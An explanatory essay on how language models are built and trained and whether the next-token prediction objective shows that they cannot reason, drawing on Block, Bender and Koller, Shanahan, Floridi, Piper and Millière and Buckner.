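# Next-token prediction and reasoning: what a language model's training objective does and does not tell us

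## What are the architecture, the training algorithm, the training task and the learned solution?

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train these models to predict the next word, or piece of a word, at every point in an enormous body of writing. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) describes a popular view among AI modellers that the systems are therefore "just next token predictors". Many people conclude from this that such systems cannot reason.

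The people who build a language model choose its architecture (the form of the network), a training algorithm (the procedure for adjusting the network) and a training task, or objective (what the network is scored on). They do not choose the learned solution, which is the computation the trained network carries out, and they cannot find it simply by inspecting the network. Strictly, "next-token prediction" refers only to the training task.

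### One prompt, from text to probabilities

Before a language model processes the prompt "7 × 8 =", a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and produces. A token may be a whole word, but text is often split in odd places. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", and that the older GPT-3 takes "940" as a single token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". In this example, we assume that the prompt becomes four tokens, "7", "×", "8" and "=", and that "56" is a single token.

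The network is a transformer, a design introduced in 2017. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that this design has stayed remarkably constant across most major models. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), adds information about the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has two components. The first is a set of attention heads, which compute how much weight each position should give to its own vector and to those at earlier positions, then mix the vectors using those weights. This is how the vector at "=" can take in information from "7", "×" and "8". The second is a feedforward layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

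After the last block, the network converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of tokens or more. These scores, called logits, can be any number, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, "56", "54" and "63", with scores of 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be about 20.1, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 23.8, gives probabilities of roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

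The sequence of operations is also the same for every prompt. Whatever makes "56" rank highest lies in the weights, the adjustable numbers in the attention heads, the feedforward layers and the conversions at either end. Millière and Buckner count between ten billion and a trillion weights in a large model. One can therefore know every operation and still not know how the network gets from 7 and 8 to 56. It might have stored the answer whole or might assemble it from parts.

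### How the training task scores a prediction

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, and a model that has had no other training is called a base model. The training data is ordinary text, such as websites, books, encyclopedias, academic articles and computer code. Nobody has to label it, because the right answer at each position is the token that comes next in the text.

The score is the loss, the number that training drives down. For next-token prediction it is the average surprise at the true next token:

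Loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, T is the number of tokens scored, the sum runs over all of them, and p is the probability that the model gave to xₜ after seeing the earlier tokens. If the text reads "7 × 8 = 56" and the model gave "56" a probability of 0.5, that token costs 1 bit. At a probability of 0.9 the cost falls to about 0.15 bits. At 0.01 it rises to about 6.6 bits, so confident mistakes are expensive. (Programmers usually take the natural logarithm, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

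During training, the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, not from its own guesses. This is called teacher forcing. Even if the model would have put "54" after the equals sign, it predicts the following token from text that contains "56". Because the whole text is available in advance, the network can compute its predictions for every position at once. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes pre-training as a series of classification problems with a growing context.

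At each position, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Tokens* that this counts a deviation from the text as an error even where another continuation would have done equally well. If the text has "mother", for example, probability placed on "mom" does not lower the loss. They worry that the loss can also penalise a correct line of reasoning for its wording. They are right about any single example, but the effect is milder over many examples, because the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows such a context. A well-trained model will therefore give some probability to both words.

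For the question of reasoning, it matters more that the formula has no term for how the model arrived at its probability. A network that had stored "7 × 8 = 56" as a phrase and a network that multiplied would receive the same score for "56" if both gave it the same probability.

### How training changes the weights, and when it stops

The weights start out random, and the first predictions are no better than chance. The training algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, then improves them in small steps. For each weight w it works out how much the loss would change if w changed slightly, and it moves w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

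new w = old w − η × (∂Loss/∂w)

The symbol η stands for the step size. In the three-token example, the calculation starts with the slope of the loss with respect to each token's score. With natural logarithms, this slope is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. It is 0.84 − 1 = −0.16 for "56", 0.11 for "54" and 0.04 for "63". Moving against the slope raises the score of "56" and lowers the other two, "54" more than "63". Backpropagation uses these slopes to compute the slope for every weight in the network, working backward through the blocks. The algorithm repeats this process on other text many times.

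Attention lets later positions draw on the vectors at earlier ones, so during training an error at a later token also changes how the network processes earlier tokens. In "7 × 8 = 56", the vector at "8" contributes to predicting "=", but training also shapes it to help predict "56". "It only has to get the next word right" is therefore too narrow a description even of the training signal. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines this effect. In experiments on certain synthetic tasks, each vector held only what helped predict the very next token, but a growing body of work finds that transformers sometimes learn a good deal more.

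After training, the weights stay fixed. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) contrasts this with biological brains, where learning and perception are not separate phases. A user who tells a chatbot that 7 × 8 is 54 changes none of its weights, but the claim becomes part of the text on which the next prediction depends. That text alone can change the output considerably. For example, after a few pairs of English and French sentences, a model will often translate the next English sentence, which researchers call in-context learning. But the model is no longer performing the training task when it answers, because it computes no loss and there is no true next token to compare with its own.

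### From one token to an answer

A single pass through the network produces probabilities for the next token, and a small program around the network then picks a token, often with some randomness. To produce a longer text, the program appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs the network again, a process called autoregressive generation. Given "7 × 8 =", the program might pick "56" after the first pass and a full stop after the second.

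Because the loop feeds each written result back into the input, a model can use its own text as a scratchpad. To compute 17 × 24, for example, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68 before giving 408. Researchers call such intermediate text a chain of thought. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) calls it a remarkable discovery that simply adding the instruction to "think step by step" improved models' performance on reasoning tasks. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which models chose among gambles. With a chain of thought, the models nearly always picked the gamble with the best expected value. Without one, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities.

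Most systems the public uses have also gone through post-training, later stages of training that change the model's behaviour using scores other than the next-token loss.

### What each of the four fixes

The architecture is the fixed form of the network, including how many blocks it has, how wide the vectors are and how attention combines them. Each setting of the weights makes the network compute a particular function from text to probabilities. The architecture determines, before any training, which functions are possible, but not which of them the network computes. A transformer has the same architecture before and after training, but with its initial random weights it produces gibberish.

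The training algorithm searches among the possible settings of the weights. It starts from a random setting and adjusts it in small steps meant to reduce the loss, since trying every setting would be infeasible with billions of weights. The final setting can depend on the starting point, the step size and the order of the examples. Gradient descent may therefore never find a solution that the architecture can represent, even if that solution has a low loss.

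The training task defines the score that the training algorithm optimises. Song, Yang and Wang (2016), who trained small networks as models of brain circuits, write in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* that optimisation specifies "the desired output but not the manner in which to achieve this output". This appealed to neuroscientists, who could train a network on a task that an animal performs and then examine the mechanism that had formed. Doing so would have been pointless if the task had already dictated the mechanism.

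The learned solution is the computation that the trained weights carry out, which nobody wrote down in advance. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while running that code produces millions of weights. Students can learn to understand the code in a course, but although every weight can be inspected, Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody they knew felt able to explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They suspect that part of the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. Three short rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without ever losing, whereas nobody has found a compact set of rules for judging a position in Go, and a network that plays Go well has to reflect that complexity somehow.

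In their argument, the training data also shapes the solution, along with the architecture, the algorithm and the task. Most of the information in a trained network comes from the world through the training examples, and very little comes from the few pages of code. If the internet were replaced with nothing but French novels, while the architecture, the algorithm and the loss formula stayed the same, training would find a different solution, and there would be little reason to expect it to be good at 7 × 8. The loss is an average over the training distribution, which is the kinds of text in the proportions in which they occur, so a complete description of a next-token prediction task has to include the text being predicted.

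Ku and colleagues fit all this into a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 for studying any system that processes information. Marr's computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and procedures it uses to solve that problem, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those procedures. People define a language model's training objective explicitly, so researchers have a solid starting point at the computational level. But training produces the procedures at the algorithmic level, and researchers have to discover them. Whether a system reasons is, on most understandings of the word, a question about the algorithmic level.

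### Three things that "it predicts the next token" can mean

Every base model is a next-token predictor in the sense that its developers selected its weights using a score for how well it predicts the next token.

"Next-token prediction" can also describe the form of the output. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token and generates text one token at a time. This is true of trained and untrained models, and of a model writing a sonnet or checking a proof, so it explains little about any of them. A chess program likewise outputs one move at a time, whether it searches millions of positions first or moves at random. Grzankowski and colleagues make the point with two imaginary models, one for questions about baseball and the other for advice on baking. Both produce next tokens, so their shared output format cannot explain why the first is good at answering questions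 about the pitchers of the 1970s but useless on how to whisk an egg.

"Just predicts the next word" can also be meant as an account of how the model computes its output. Older language models, called n-gram models, counted how often each word followed the preceding few words in a body of text and turned the counts into probabilities. People who say that a transformer "just predicts the next word" often seem to have a similarly simple method in mind, but the phrase describes what the model computes without specifying how. Only a claim about how the model computes its output bears on whether it reasons, and neither its training history nor its output format establishes such a claim.

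The meanings are easy to confuse, even in careful writing. Shanahan's argument concerns knowledge and belief, though it includes a sentence that sounds like a statement about method. He says of a bare language model that "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". He holds that a model that has only text cannot judge what is true, whatever mechanisms it may contain, because it has no access to an external reality to check its words against. This leaves open how the model gets from 17 × 24 to 408, and Shanahan expressly declines to claim that a system built on a language model could never, in principle, deserve to be described in terms of reason. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* is blunter and calls the whole emphasis on next-token prediction "a confusion of levels".

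### A working definition of reasoning

A modest, testable definition of reasoning is reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps, each used by the next, with a procedure that also works on new cases. An adult who answers "56" to "7 × 8" is usually just remembering. An adult who works out 17 × 24 by adding 340 and 68 is reasoning, because a different partial result would have changed the answer and the method also works for numbers they have never multiplied. The definition does not require consciousness or spoken words, and the steps may be written out or take place inside the network. Some stricter definitions would exclude much of what this one includes.

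Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that shows the trouble with judging intelligence by answers without considering the process that produces them. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence, by which he meant something like the possession of thought or reason, is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The number of conversations that two parties could type in an hour is vast but finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers, with ample time and money, who pick out all the conversations in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by imagining what his Aunt Bertha would say, and record them on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator replies with C, the machine looks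 for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on for the hour.

The replies would be sensible throughout, but Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves on to the other. The games are brilliant, but we can't judge the man's ability from them. Block allows that a machine equipped with general methods of learning and problem solving would have intelligence of its own. The lookup machine lacks intelligence because of how it produces its replies, and it fails the working definition for the same reason. Every conclusion is already on the tape, so nothing in the machine leads from premises to a conclusion, and it has nothing to print when a conversation is not on the tape.

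*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. The working definition is compatible with either explanation, because it covers both the steps and performance on new cases, which we can observe from outside.

A more practical objection is that nobody could build Block's lookup machine. Block calculates that if there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and people exchange a hundred sentences an hour, there are 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible, which is reasonable for a claim about the concept of intelligence. But a network with at most a trillion or so weights cannot contain a table that large, so no actual language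 model is a complete lookup machine.

Block suggested that a partial lookup table, with a modest store of replies and a few conversational tricks, might do as well in such a test as most people would. Neural networks can also store a great deal. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks retrieved the right labels for millions of examples that the experimenters had labelled at random, so there was no rule to learn. Language models are trained on trillions of tokens, which may well include the questions that examiners later put to them. For these reasons, a correct answer alone is weak evidence of reasoning. Millière and Buckner think that language models are more than lookup machines, but they propose treating the lookup machine as the null hypothesis until evidence about a particular model rules it out.

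## Is it a category error to infer from the training task that a model cannot reason?

In June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper argued in The Atlantic that large language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". He wrote that they produce writing "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word is likely to come next. The blogger jsr6720 quoted the sentence in *AI and the Man Behind the Curtain* and judged it an oversimplification that still quickly conveys the main point. Kelsey Piper's 2026 reply in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, calls such claims "highbrow misinformation", a term Joseph Heath coined for statements about climate change that are rarely technically false but leave educated readers with the wrong picture.

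Harper's sentence is a compressed form of the argument from the objective, which moves from what training scores a model on to what the model cannot do. With every step written out, it looks like this:

1. A language model's training task is to predict the next token.
2. Predicting the next token is a different thing from reasoning.
3. A system acquires only the capacities that its training task names.
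4. Therefore, a language model cannot reason.

People usually state the first two premises and the conclusion but leave out the premise about capacities. The conclusion does not follow without it, because reasoning might be one of the ways a network gets its predictions right. Adding the premise makes the argument valid, so the remaining question is whether the premise is true.

Taken literally, the premise is false, and two of the best-known critics of language models supply a counterexample. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, cite studies in which models trained only to predict text had learned a good deal about English subject-verb agreement and about how words group into phrases. The next-token loss has no separate term for grammar, but after "the keys to the cabinet", "are" is a better guess than "is", so a network that tracks the subject of the sentence will have a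 lower loss. If models can learn grammar because it improves prediction, the absence of reasoning from the loss formula cannot show that they will never learn to reason in the same way. Experiments on small networks with known tasks are more direct evidence against the premise.

The word "predict" adds to the confusion. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, a guide for researchers who talk to journalists, notes that the field has used the word since at least the 1990s for routine tasks such as sorting texts into classes, and that researchers don't take it to imply thinking. People outside the field may well take it that way, since a person generally has to understand something to predict it. The technical sense leaves open whether a model thinks.

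Most scholars who argue from training to incapacity rely on something more careful than the hidden premise.

### What a model could not learn from text alone

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue from the data. They define meaning as a relation between a piece of language and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intent i. For example, M pairs "Open the window!" with the wish that somebody open an actual window. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. The training data of a text-only system contains expressions, which Bender and Koller call form, but no intents. They conclude that such a system cannot learn M, even in principle.

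Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which knows no English and cannot see the islands, taps into the cable. It is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that when A mentioned ropes and nails. But when a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no idea what the words refer to and cannot help. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller typed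 in a similar plea.

This argument is much better than the one with the hidden premise that a system learns only what its score names. It claims that a system cannot learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it, which is at least plausible. The bear is a weaker illustration than it looks, though. The octopus has read only two people's notes about their daily lives, whereas a language model's training text includes a great deal about bears, sticks and how people have defended themselves. The octopus may fail because it has read so little. Bender and Koller hold that no amount of further text would help, since it would all still be form, but that claim depends on their definition of meaning rather than on the story.

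Even if they are right about meaning, it does not follow that a language model cannot reason. Shanahan, who shares many of their doubts, thinks that a simple question-answering system built on a language model has no beliefs in the full sense of the word, but he finds the question of reasoning harder to settle, because the validity of an argument in formal logic does not depend on its content. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, we can infer that Gilfred is splonky without knowing what a squirgle is. The octopus could make this inference, and it could learn long multiplication from telegrams too. Its ignorance of the world would matter for practical reasoning about ropes and coconuts, which requires knowing what the words refer to.

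Bender and Koller's standard favours the possibility of learning to reason from text. A written argument contains its premises, steps and conclusion, so the data include both sides of the relation between premises and conclusions. Shanahan observes that published text contains many reasoning problems with their correct answers. A network may still fail to learn from them, but not because the relevant information was missing.

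Bender and three co-authors popularized "stochastic parrots" as a name for language models in a 2021 paper. They wrote that the text a model generates is not grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind. Their reason, quoted in *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and Street, 2025), was that "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". This infers what the trained network contains from a fact about its data. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people with intentions wrote the text, so a network that learns to predict it may come to represent those intentions. They find this especially plausible after post-training on human preferences, where the reward is an estimate of what people will like. Their reply shows only that such representations are possible, but Bender and her co-authors claimed that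 they are absent, which a description of the training data cannot establish.

### Shanahan's "engineering fact"

Shanahan considers the suggestion that a model which solves unfamiliar reasoning problems must be doing more than "just" next-token prediction. He answers that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does", but he finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is sufficient for solving reasoning problems the model has not seen before, even if unreliably. He therefore accepts the first premise of the argument from the objective without drawing its conclusion that a model cannot reason.

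Shanahan's reservation is about whether a model's reasoning can be trusted. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules, deserves trust because each step of its computation corresponds to a valid step in the inference. There is no such guarantee for a bare language model, which Shanahan thinks produces arguments by completing patterns from its training data or its prompt. In his example, the prompt shows "brink, brank" leading to "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" leading to "spluffy", so the likely continuation of "crick, crack" is "cruck".

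It is hard to say how far this differs from following a rule. The completion "cruck" applies a general pattern to an item that was not in the prompt. If the pattern were instead "all X are Y, Z is an X, so Z is Y", completing it correctly for squirgles would look very much like applying a rule of inference. Shanahan allows that a large enough model may acquire a pattern-completion mechanism "with a degree of generality", but he worries that nothing guarantees it will derive only truths from truths. He says that to fully trust a bare language model's arguments, we would have to reverse engineer it and find a mechanism that is faithful to logic. He is asking for evidence about the solution the model learned, and a model could in principle meet that standard.

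Shanahan also describes a thought experiment that counts strongly against inferring a model's abilities from its training objective, although he uses it for a different purpose. In it, a network is never trained on next-token prediction. It starts by producing random tokens, and an astronomical number of human raters reward whatever they like. At first they reward chance fragments such as "he said", then phrases, then whole sentences. After an extremely long time, the network has abilities comparable to those of an ordinary language model. Nobody could do this in practice, but if two models could reach the same abilities through quite different training tasks, we cannot tell what either can do from the name of its training task. Shanahan himself concludes that the nature of the final product matters more than the process that produced it.

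### A stochastic core and an abductive appearance

A more recent version of the argument concerns abduction, which is inference from an effect to a likely cause. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn and concludes that it has rained is reasoning abductively. In the stricter form, called inference to the best explanation, the person compares rain with a sprinkler and picks whichever explains the evidence better. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models have "a stochastic core and an abductive appearance", where "stochastic" means involving chance.

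Floridi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The chatbot mentions a weak battery and thick engine oil, then names the battery as the most likely cause, as a mechanic might. They say the model does this without comparing any hypotheses. It reproduces the form of the many explanations of car trouble in its training text, which tend to list some causes and end with the most likely one. They think the output resembles a mechanic's reasoning because people wrote the training text, much of it by reasoning abductively, and the model absorbed the resulting patterns.

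Floridi and colleagues also address the objection that models sometimes do better than people on reasoning tests. They answer that the model may have seen many similar examples. Their December 2025 paper treats GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's latest model, as a token-completion model like its predecessors. GPT-5.1 writes hidden tokens as a scratchpad before it answers, and they regard this "reasoning" as an advanced use of the same token completion.

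Their contrast between stochastic and abductive does not hold up well, because a process can be both. They acknowledge this when they discuss Bayesian networks, which are programs that represent causes and effects as linked probabilities. Such a program can compute the most probable explanation of a patient's symptoms, and in their view it effectively performs inference to the best explanation. They could answer that a Bayesian network assigns probabilities to diseases, whereas a language model assigns them to tokens. But tokens are the model's output, and the form of the output doesn't tell us whether anything inside the model represents a flat battery, or whether the model compares that explanation with thick oil.

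Randomness in a model's output is also poor evidence of how the model produced it. Chance enters a language model through its random starting weights and the program that picks each token, but the calculation that turns a prompt into token probabilities is not random. Floridi and colleagues point out that whether something counts as random can depend on the level of description. A man tosses a coin each morning and wears a suit if it lands heads. His clothes look random to his neighbours, but anyone who knows about the coin can predict them perfectly. Similarly, a program could calculate a result correctly and then choose at random between several ways of wording it.

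Their stronger evidence is behavioural, from studies in which models solved a puzzle but failed a slightly altered version of it. These failures are evidence about particular trained models, and they would count just as much if the models had been trained on a different task.

### Piper's two replies to Harper

Piper first disputes the premise that a language model's task is to predict the next token. She says this describes only the first stage of training. She installed a base model, GPT-2, on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence instead of answering, and invented a president who had resigned under fire. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer the question because later training taught them to follow instructions and give responses that users and developers approve of. She concludes that they are not simply next-token predictors.

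A reader of Piper's column objected that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, since later training only shifts their probabilities. The reader is right about the form of the output, and Piper is right that the training task has changed, but neither fact shows how the network arrives at its probabilities.

A more serious weakness of her reply is that it doesn't challenge the hidden premise. Answering Harper by correcting the name of the training task concedes that the name matters. Piper suggests that it would be far more accurate to describe chatbots as machines for finding the response that will earn the most approval from their creators. A sceptic could accept this and argue that earning approval is different from reasoning, so a system trained to earn approval cannot reason. That argument would fail for the same reason as the original.

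Piper also asks why a chatbot can produce highly surprising text on request if all it can do is supply the most likely next word. This is less puzzling than she suggests, because a prompt that asks for something surprising makes a surprising sentence likely to come next.

Her other reply is about what the systems do. While she drafted the column, Claude was modifying the code of a computer game. The game crashed, and she told Claude that there was a screenshot on her desktop. Claude found it, read the error message and fixed the fault, and the game worked when she played it again. This bears directly on the conclusion that Harper was defending, because Claude is unlikely to have had a stored answer for a crash caused by changes that the two of them had just made. But it is a single anecdote from a satisfied user. The reader who objected had used the same company's model to add a feature to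 a program, spent a long time hunting for its subtler bugs, and thought he had at best broken even. Both accounts are still the right sort of evidence, because they describe what the systems do.

### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner object to this inference as an example of the redescription fallacy. They define the fallacy as claiming that a system cannot have, or be a good model of, some cognitive capacity simply because one can explain its operations in less abstract and more deflating terms. People commit it when they say that a language model could not possibly reason because it only does statistics, linear algebra, or next-token prediction.

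Their first example is a piano, which is a collection of hammers striking strings. It would be absurd to conclude from this that a piano cannot produce harmony, since it produces harmony by striking the right strings together. Their more pointed example is the brain, whose activity consists of neurons firing. Nobody infers from this that brains cannot think. These deflating descriptions leave out how the parts work together, which is what matters in each case.

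Millière and Buckner say that an argument from a low-level description to an incapacity is valid if it comes with evidence that a system of the kind described is inherently incapable of the capacity in question. There is such evidence for an n-gram model that predicts from only the previous two words. It cannot add two numbers if the first appeared ten words ago, because that number has no influence on its prediction. This incapacity follows from the method given in the model's description. "It predicts the next token" specifies no method, so nothing comparable follows from it. Sceptics who want to repair the argument have to show that transformers, or transformers that learn through gradient descent, cannot carry out the relevant procedure. Some theorists have tried to show this, and whether they succeed is a matter of mathematics and experiment.

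The piano example removes an objection to the claim that language models can reason, but it is not evidence that they can, and the sceptic's conclusion could still be true. A box of loose hammers and strings also fits the description "hammers and strings", and it produces no harmony.

Millière and Buckner therefore list six kinds of evidence that could decide the matter. Four are available before training: the architecture, the learning objective, the model's size and the training data. The other two are available only afterwards. One is the model's behaviour, which researchers measure with benchmarks and targeted experiments. The other is its representations and computations, which they study by probing the network for information and by intervening on its internal workings. The argument from the objective is based on only one of these six. Millière and Buckner contend that the first four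 are often insufficient and that many of the disputes depend at least partly on what happens inside the trained model.

### Do the two explanations compete?

*Deflating Deflationism* contains the most thorough analysis of arguments from a model's causal history. It covers mental capacities in general and argues against deflationists, who hold that all attributions of mentality to language models are mistaken. It examines what makes a debunking explanation succeed in more depth than the 2024 paper on the "just next token predictors" view, which Alex Grzankowski also co-wrote. Grzankowski and colleagues sort the arguments by where they start and by what they claim about the capacity in question. Some start from how the model came about, and others from how it works or what function it performs. Some claim the capacity is superfluous because the behaviour can be fully explained without it, and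 others claim it is excluded because the model lacks something the capacity requires.

| Starting point | The capacity is superfluous | The capacity is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| How the model was trained | A model's reports of conscious experience are no evidence of consciousness, because it learned to predict text that contains such reports. | Coherent text is no evidence of understanding, because understanding comes only from a history of real conversation with other speakers. |
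| How the model works | Apparent assertions are no evidence of beliefs, because successful next-token prediction explains them. | Avoiding "pain" in a game is no evidence of pain, because matrix multiplication involves no body and pain requires one. |

Harper's claim, "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses", is an argument from superfluity. Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for such arguments. The competition condition requires the debunking and mental explanations to be rivals, so that accepting the debunking one means rejecting the mental one. The better-explanation condition requires the debunking explanation to be the better of the two.

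By writing "not … but", Harper assumes that explanations at different levels compete. But we routinely explain human behaviour at several levels without having to choose between them. A woman raises her arm because she wants to vote, and also because certain neurons fired. Some philosophers think these explanations do compete, because if the neurons are enough to move the arm, the wish contributes nothing. But that argument applies to humans as well as to language models. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore argue that the debunker must either accept that the reasoning also debunks human minds or explain why the levels compete in language models but not in people.

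Explanations from training have a further problem because next-token prediction on broad data covers a great many different tasks. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and predicting what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem. This weakens the second premise of the argument from the objective, that predicting the next token is a different thing from reasoning. The two are different in general, but some next-token problems are reasoning problems, just as some exam questions are algebra problems, and a student who answers one of those is doing algebra.

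The examples are poorly chosen, because anyone who has seen the line about Socrates in a textbook can complete it from memory, and so could a lookup table. A solver may get a problem right without reasoning, even if someone new to the problem would need to reason. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may fail to learn logical reasoning from the examples it receives. They claim only that nothing about next-token training entails that it must fail, and they establish that.

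Debunkers usually appeal to parsimony, arguing that if training already explains the output, there is no need to add a capacity to reason. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that parsimony decides between two explanations only when they are otherwise equal. "The model learned to predict the next token" fits whatever the model does, including failing a test. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally hides a marble, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. If we instead explain a model's success on this test by saying that it can track what other people believe, we commit ourselves to predictions about other tests, and those predictions may turn out to be false.

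A debunker might respond that the appeal to training does predict something: performance will drop when details of the story change. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from the hypothesis that the model relies on superficial pattern matching. They are right that next-token training is consistent with both that hypothesis and a general ability. But they go too far when they compare it to the fact that human behaviour is matter in motion, which explains everything in retrospect and predicts nothing. Researchers have derived testable predictions from the training task, and some have come true.

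Arguments from exclusion depend on a different sort of premise. Someone who says that understanding requires a history of conversation, or that pain requires a body, must show both that the model lacks this thing and that the capacity requires it. Language models clearly have no bodies, but cognitive scientists still disagree about whether consciousness requires one. Such a requirement looks even harder to defend for reasoning, because although people learn logic from teachers, a machine can check a proof using rules a programmer gave it, without having learned anything.

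### Category mistake, confusion of levels or bad inference?

Critics of the argument from the objective often call it a category error. The term goes back to the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who introduced the category mistake in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In his best-known example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the University is. The visitor assumes the University is another building, but the word refers to how everything he has already seen is organised. Ryle thought philosophers made the same mistake when they treated the mind as an extra thing alongside the body and its behaviour.

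Some versions of the complaint about language models are category errors. "Next-token prediction doesn't reason" is one if the speaker means the training task, because a training task is a way of assigning scores, not the kind of thing that can reason or fail to reason. Harper's "not by thinking but by" guessing resembles the visitor's question in another way, since it treats thinking and predicting as alternatives of the same kind, when thinking might be a way of predicting.

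The argument as a whole is not a category error. "This language model cannot reason" is a meaningful statement, and it is true of many models, including any transformer with random weights. Inferring it from the training task alone is a mistake because the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. A proof that no training on text can produce the relevant procedure would strengthen the sceptic's inference. By contrast, no further evidence could give the visitor's question a sensible answer, because there is no extra building to find. Calling the whole argument a category error suggests that the question needs no investigation, and the sceptic makes the same mistake by relying on the training task alone.

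Enthusiasts can make a category error too. Shanahan calls it "a profound category mistake" to confuse knowing that the word "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda. He asks whether knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense because "twinkle twinkle little" is not a sentence. His distinction is sound, and it means that good prediction alone does not show knowledge of a fact. But it does not justify inferring that a system only predicts because it predicts well.

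Scott Alexander's essay for Astral Codex Ten uses the phrase "confusion of levels", which is more exact than "category error". In terms of Marr's three levels, the argument mistakes a description of the problem for a description of the procedure. Ku and colleagues repeat one of Marr's examples, a cash register. At the computational level it does addition, which is why the order in which the cashier enters the goods does not change the total. Knowing that it adds does not tell us whether it uses cogs or chips, or whether it works in decimal or binary. They also mention birds, which all obey the same laws of aerodynamics but differ in how they flap and soar.

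In this scheme, "it predicts the next token" belongs to the computational level, "it works through intermediate steps" belongs to the algorithmic level, and a full account of the chips and their electrical states belongs to the implementation level. All three can be true of one model at once. A claim about the model's procedure therefore needs evidence about that procedure, not just an accurate description of the problem it solves.

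Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* confuses the code that trains a language model with the trained model itself. It rejects the idea that we do not really understand how language models work, on the grounds that the programmer Andrej Karpathy has written a complete one in 200 lines of code and explained exactly what it does. Those lines define an architecture, a training task and a training algorithm, which people fully understand. But understanding them does not mean understanding the weights that the code produces, as Lillicrap and Kording found with networks that recognise cats. The absence of reasoning from the 200 lines therefore does not show that a trained model cannot reason, because any procedure for reasoning would be in the weights.

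### What the training task makes likely

One of Marr's levels can constrain another. Aerodynamics does not determine exactly how a bird flaps, but it rules out many ways of flapping and favours others. Similarly, a training task can make certain tendencies likely in the resulting model. A sceptic can therefore argue from the training objective to the model's tendencies. This argument is weaker than the claim that the model cannot reason, and it has had some success.

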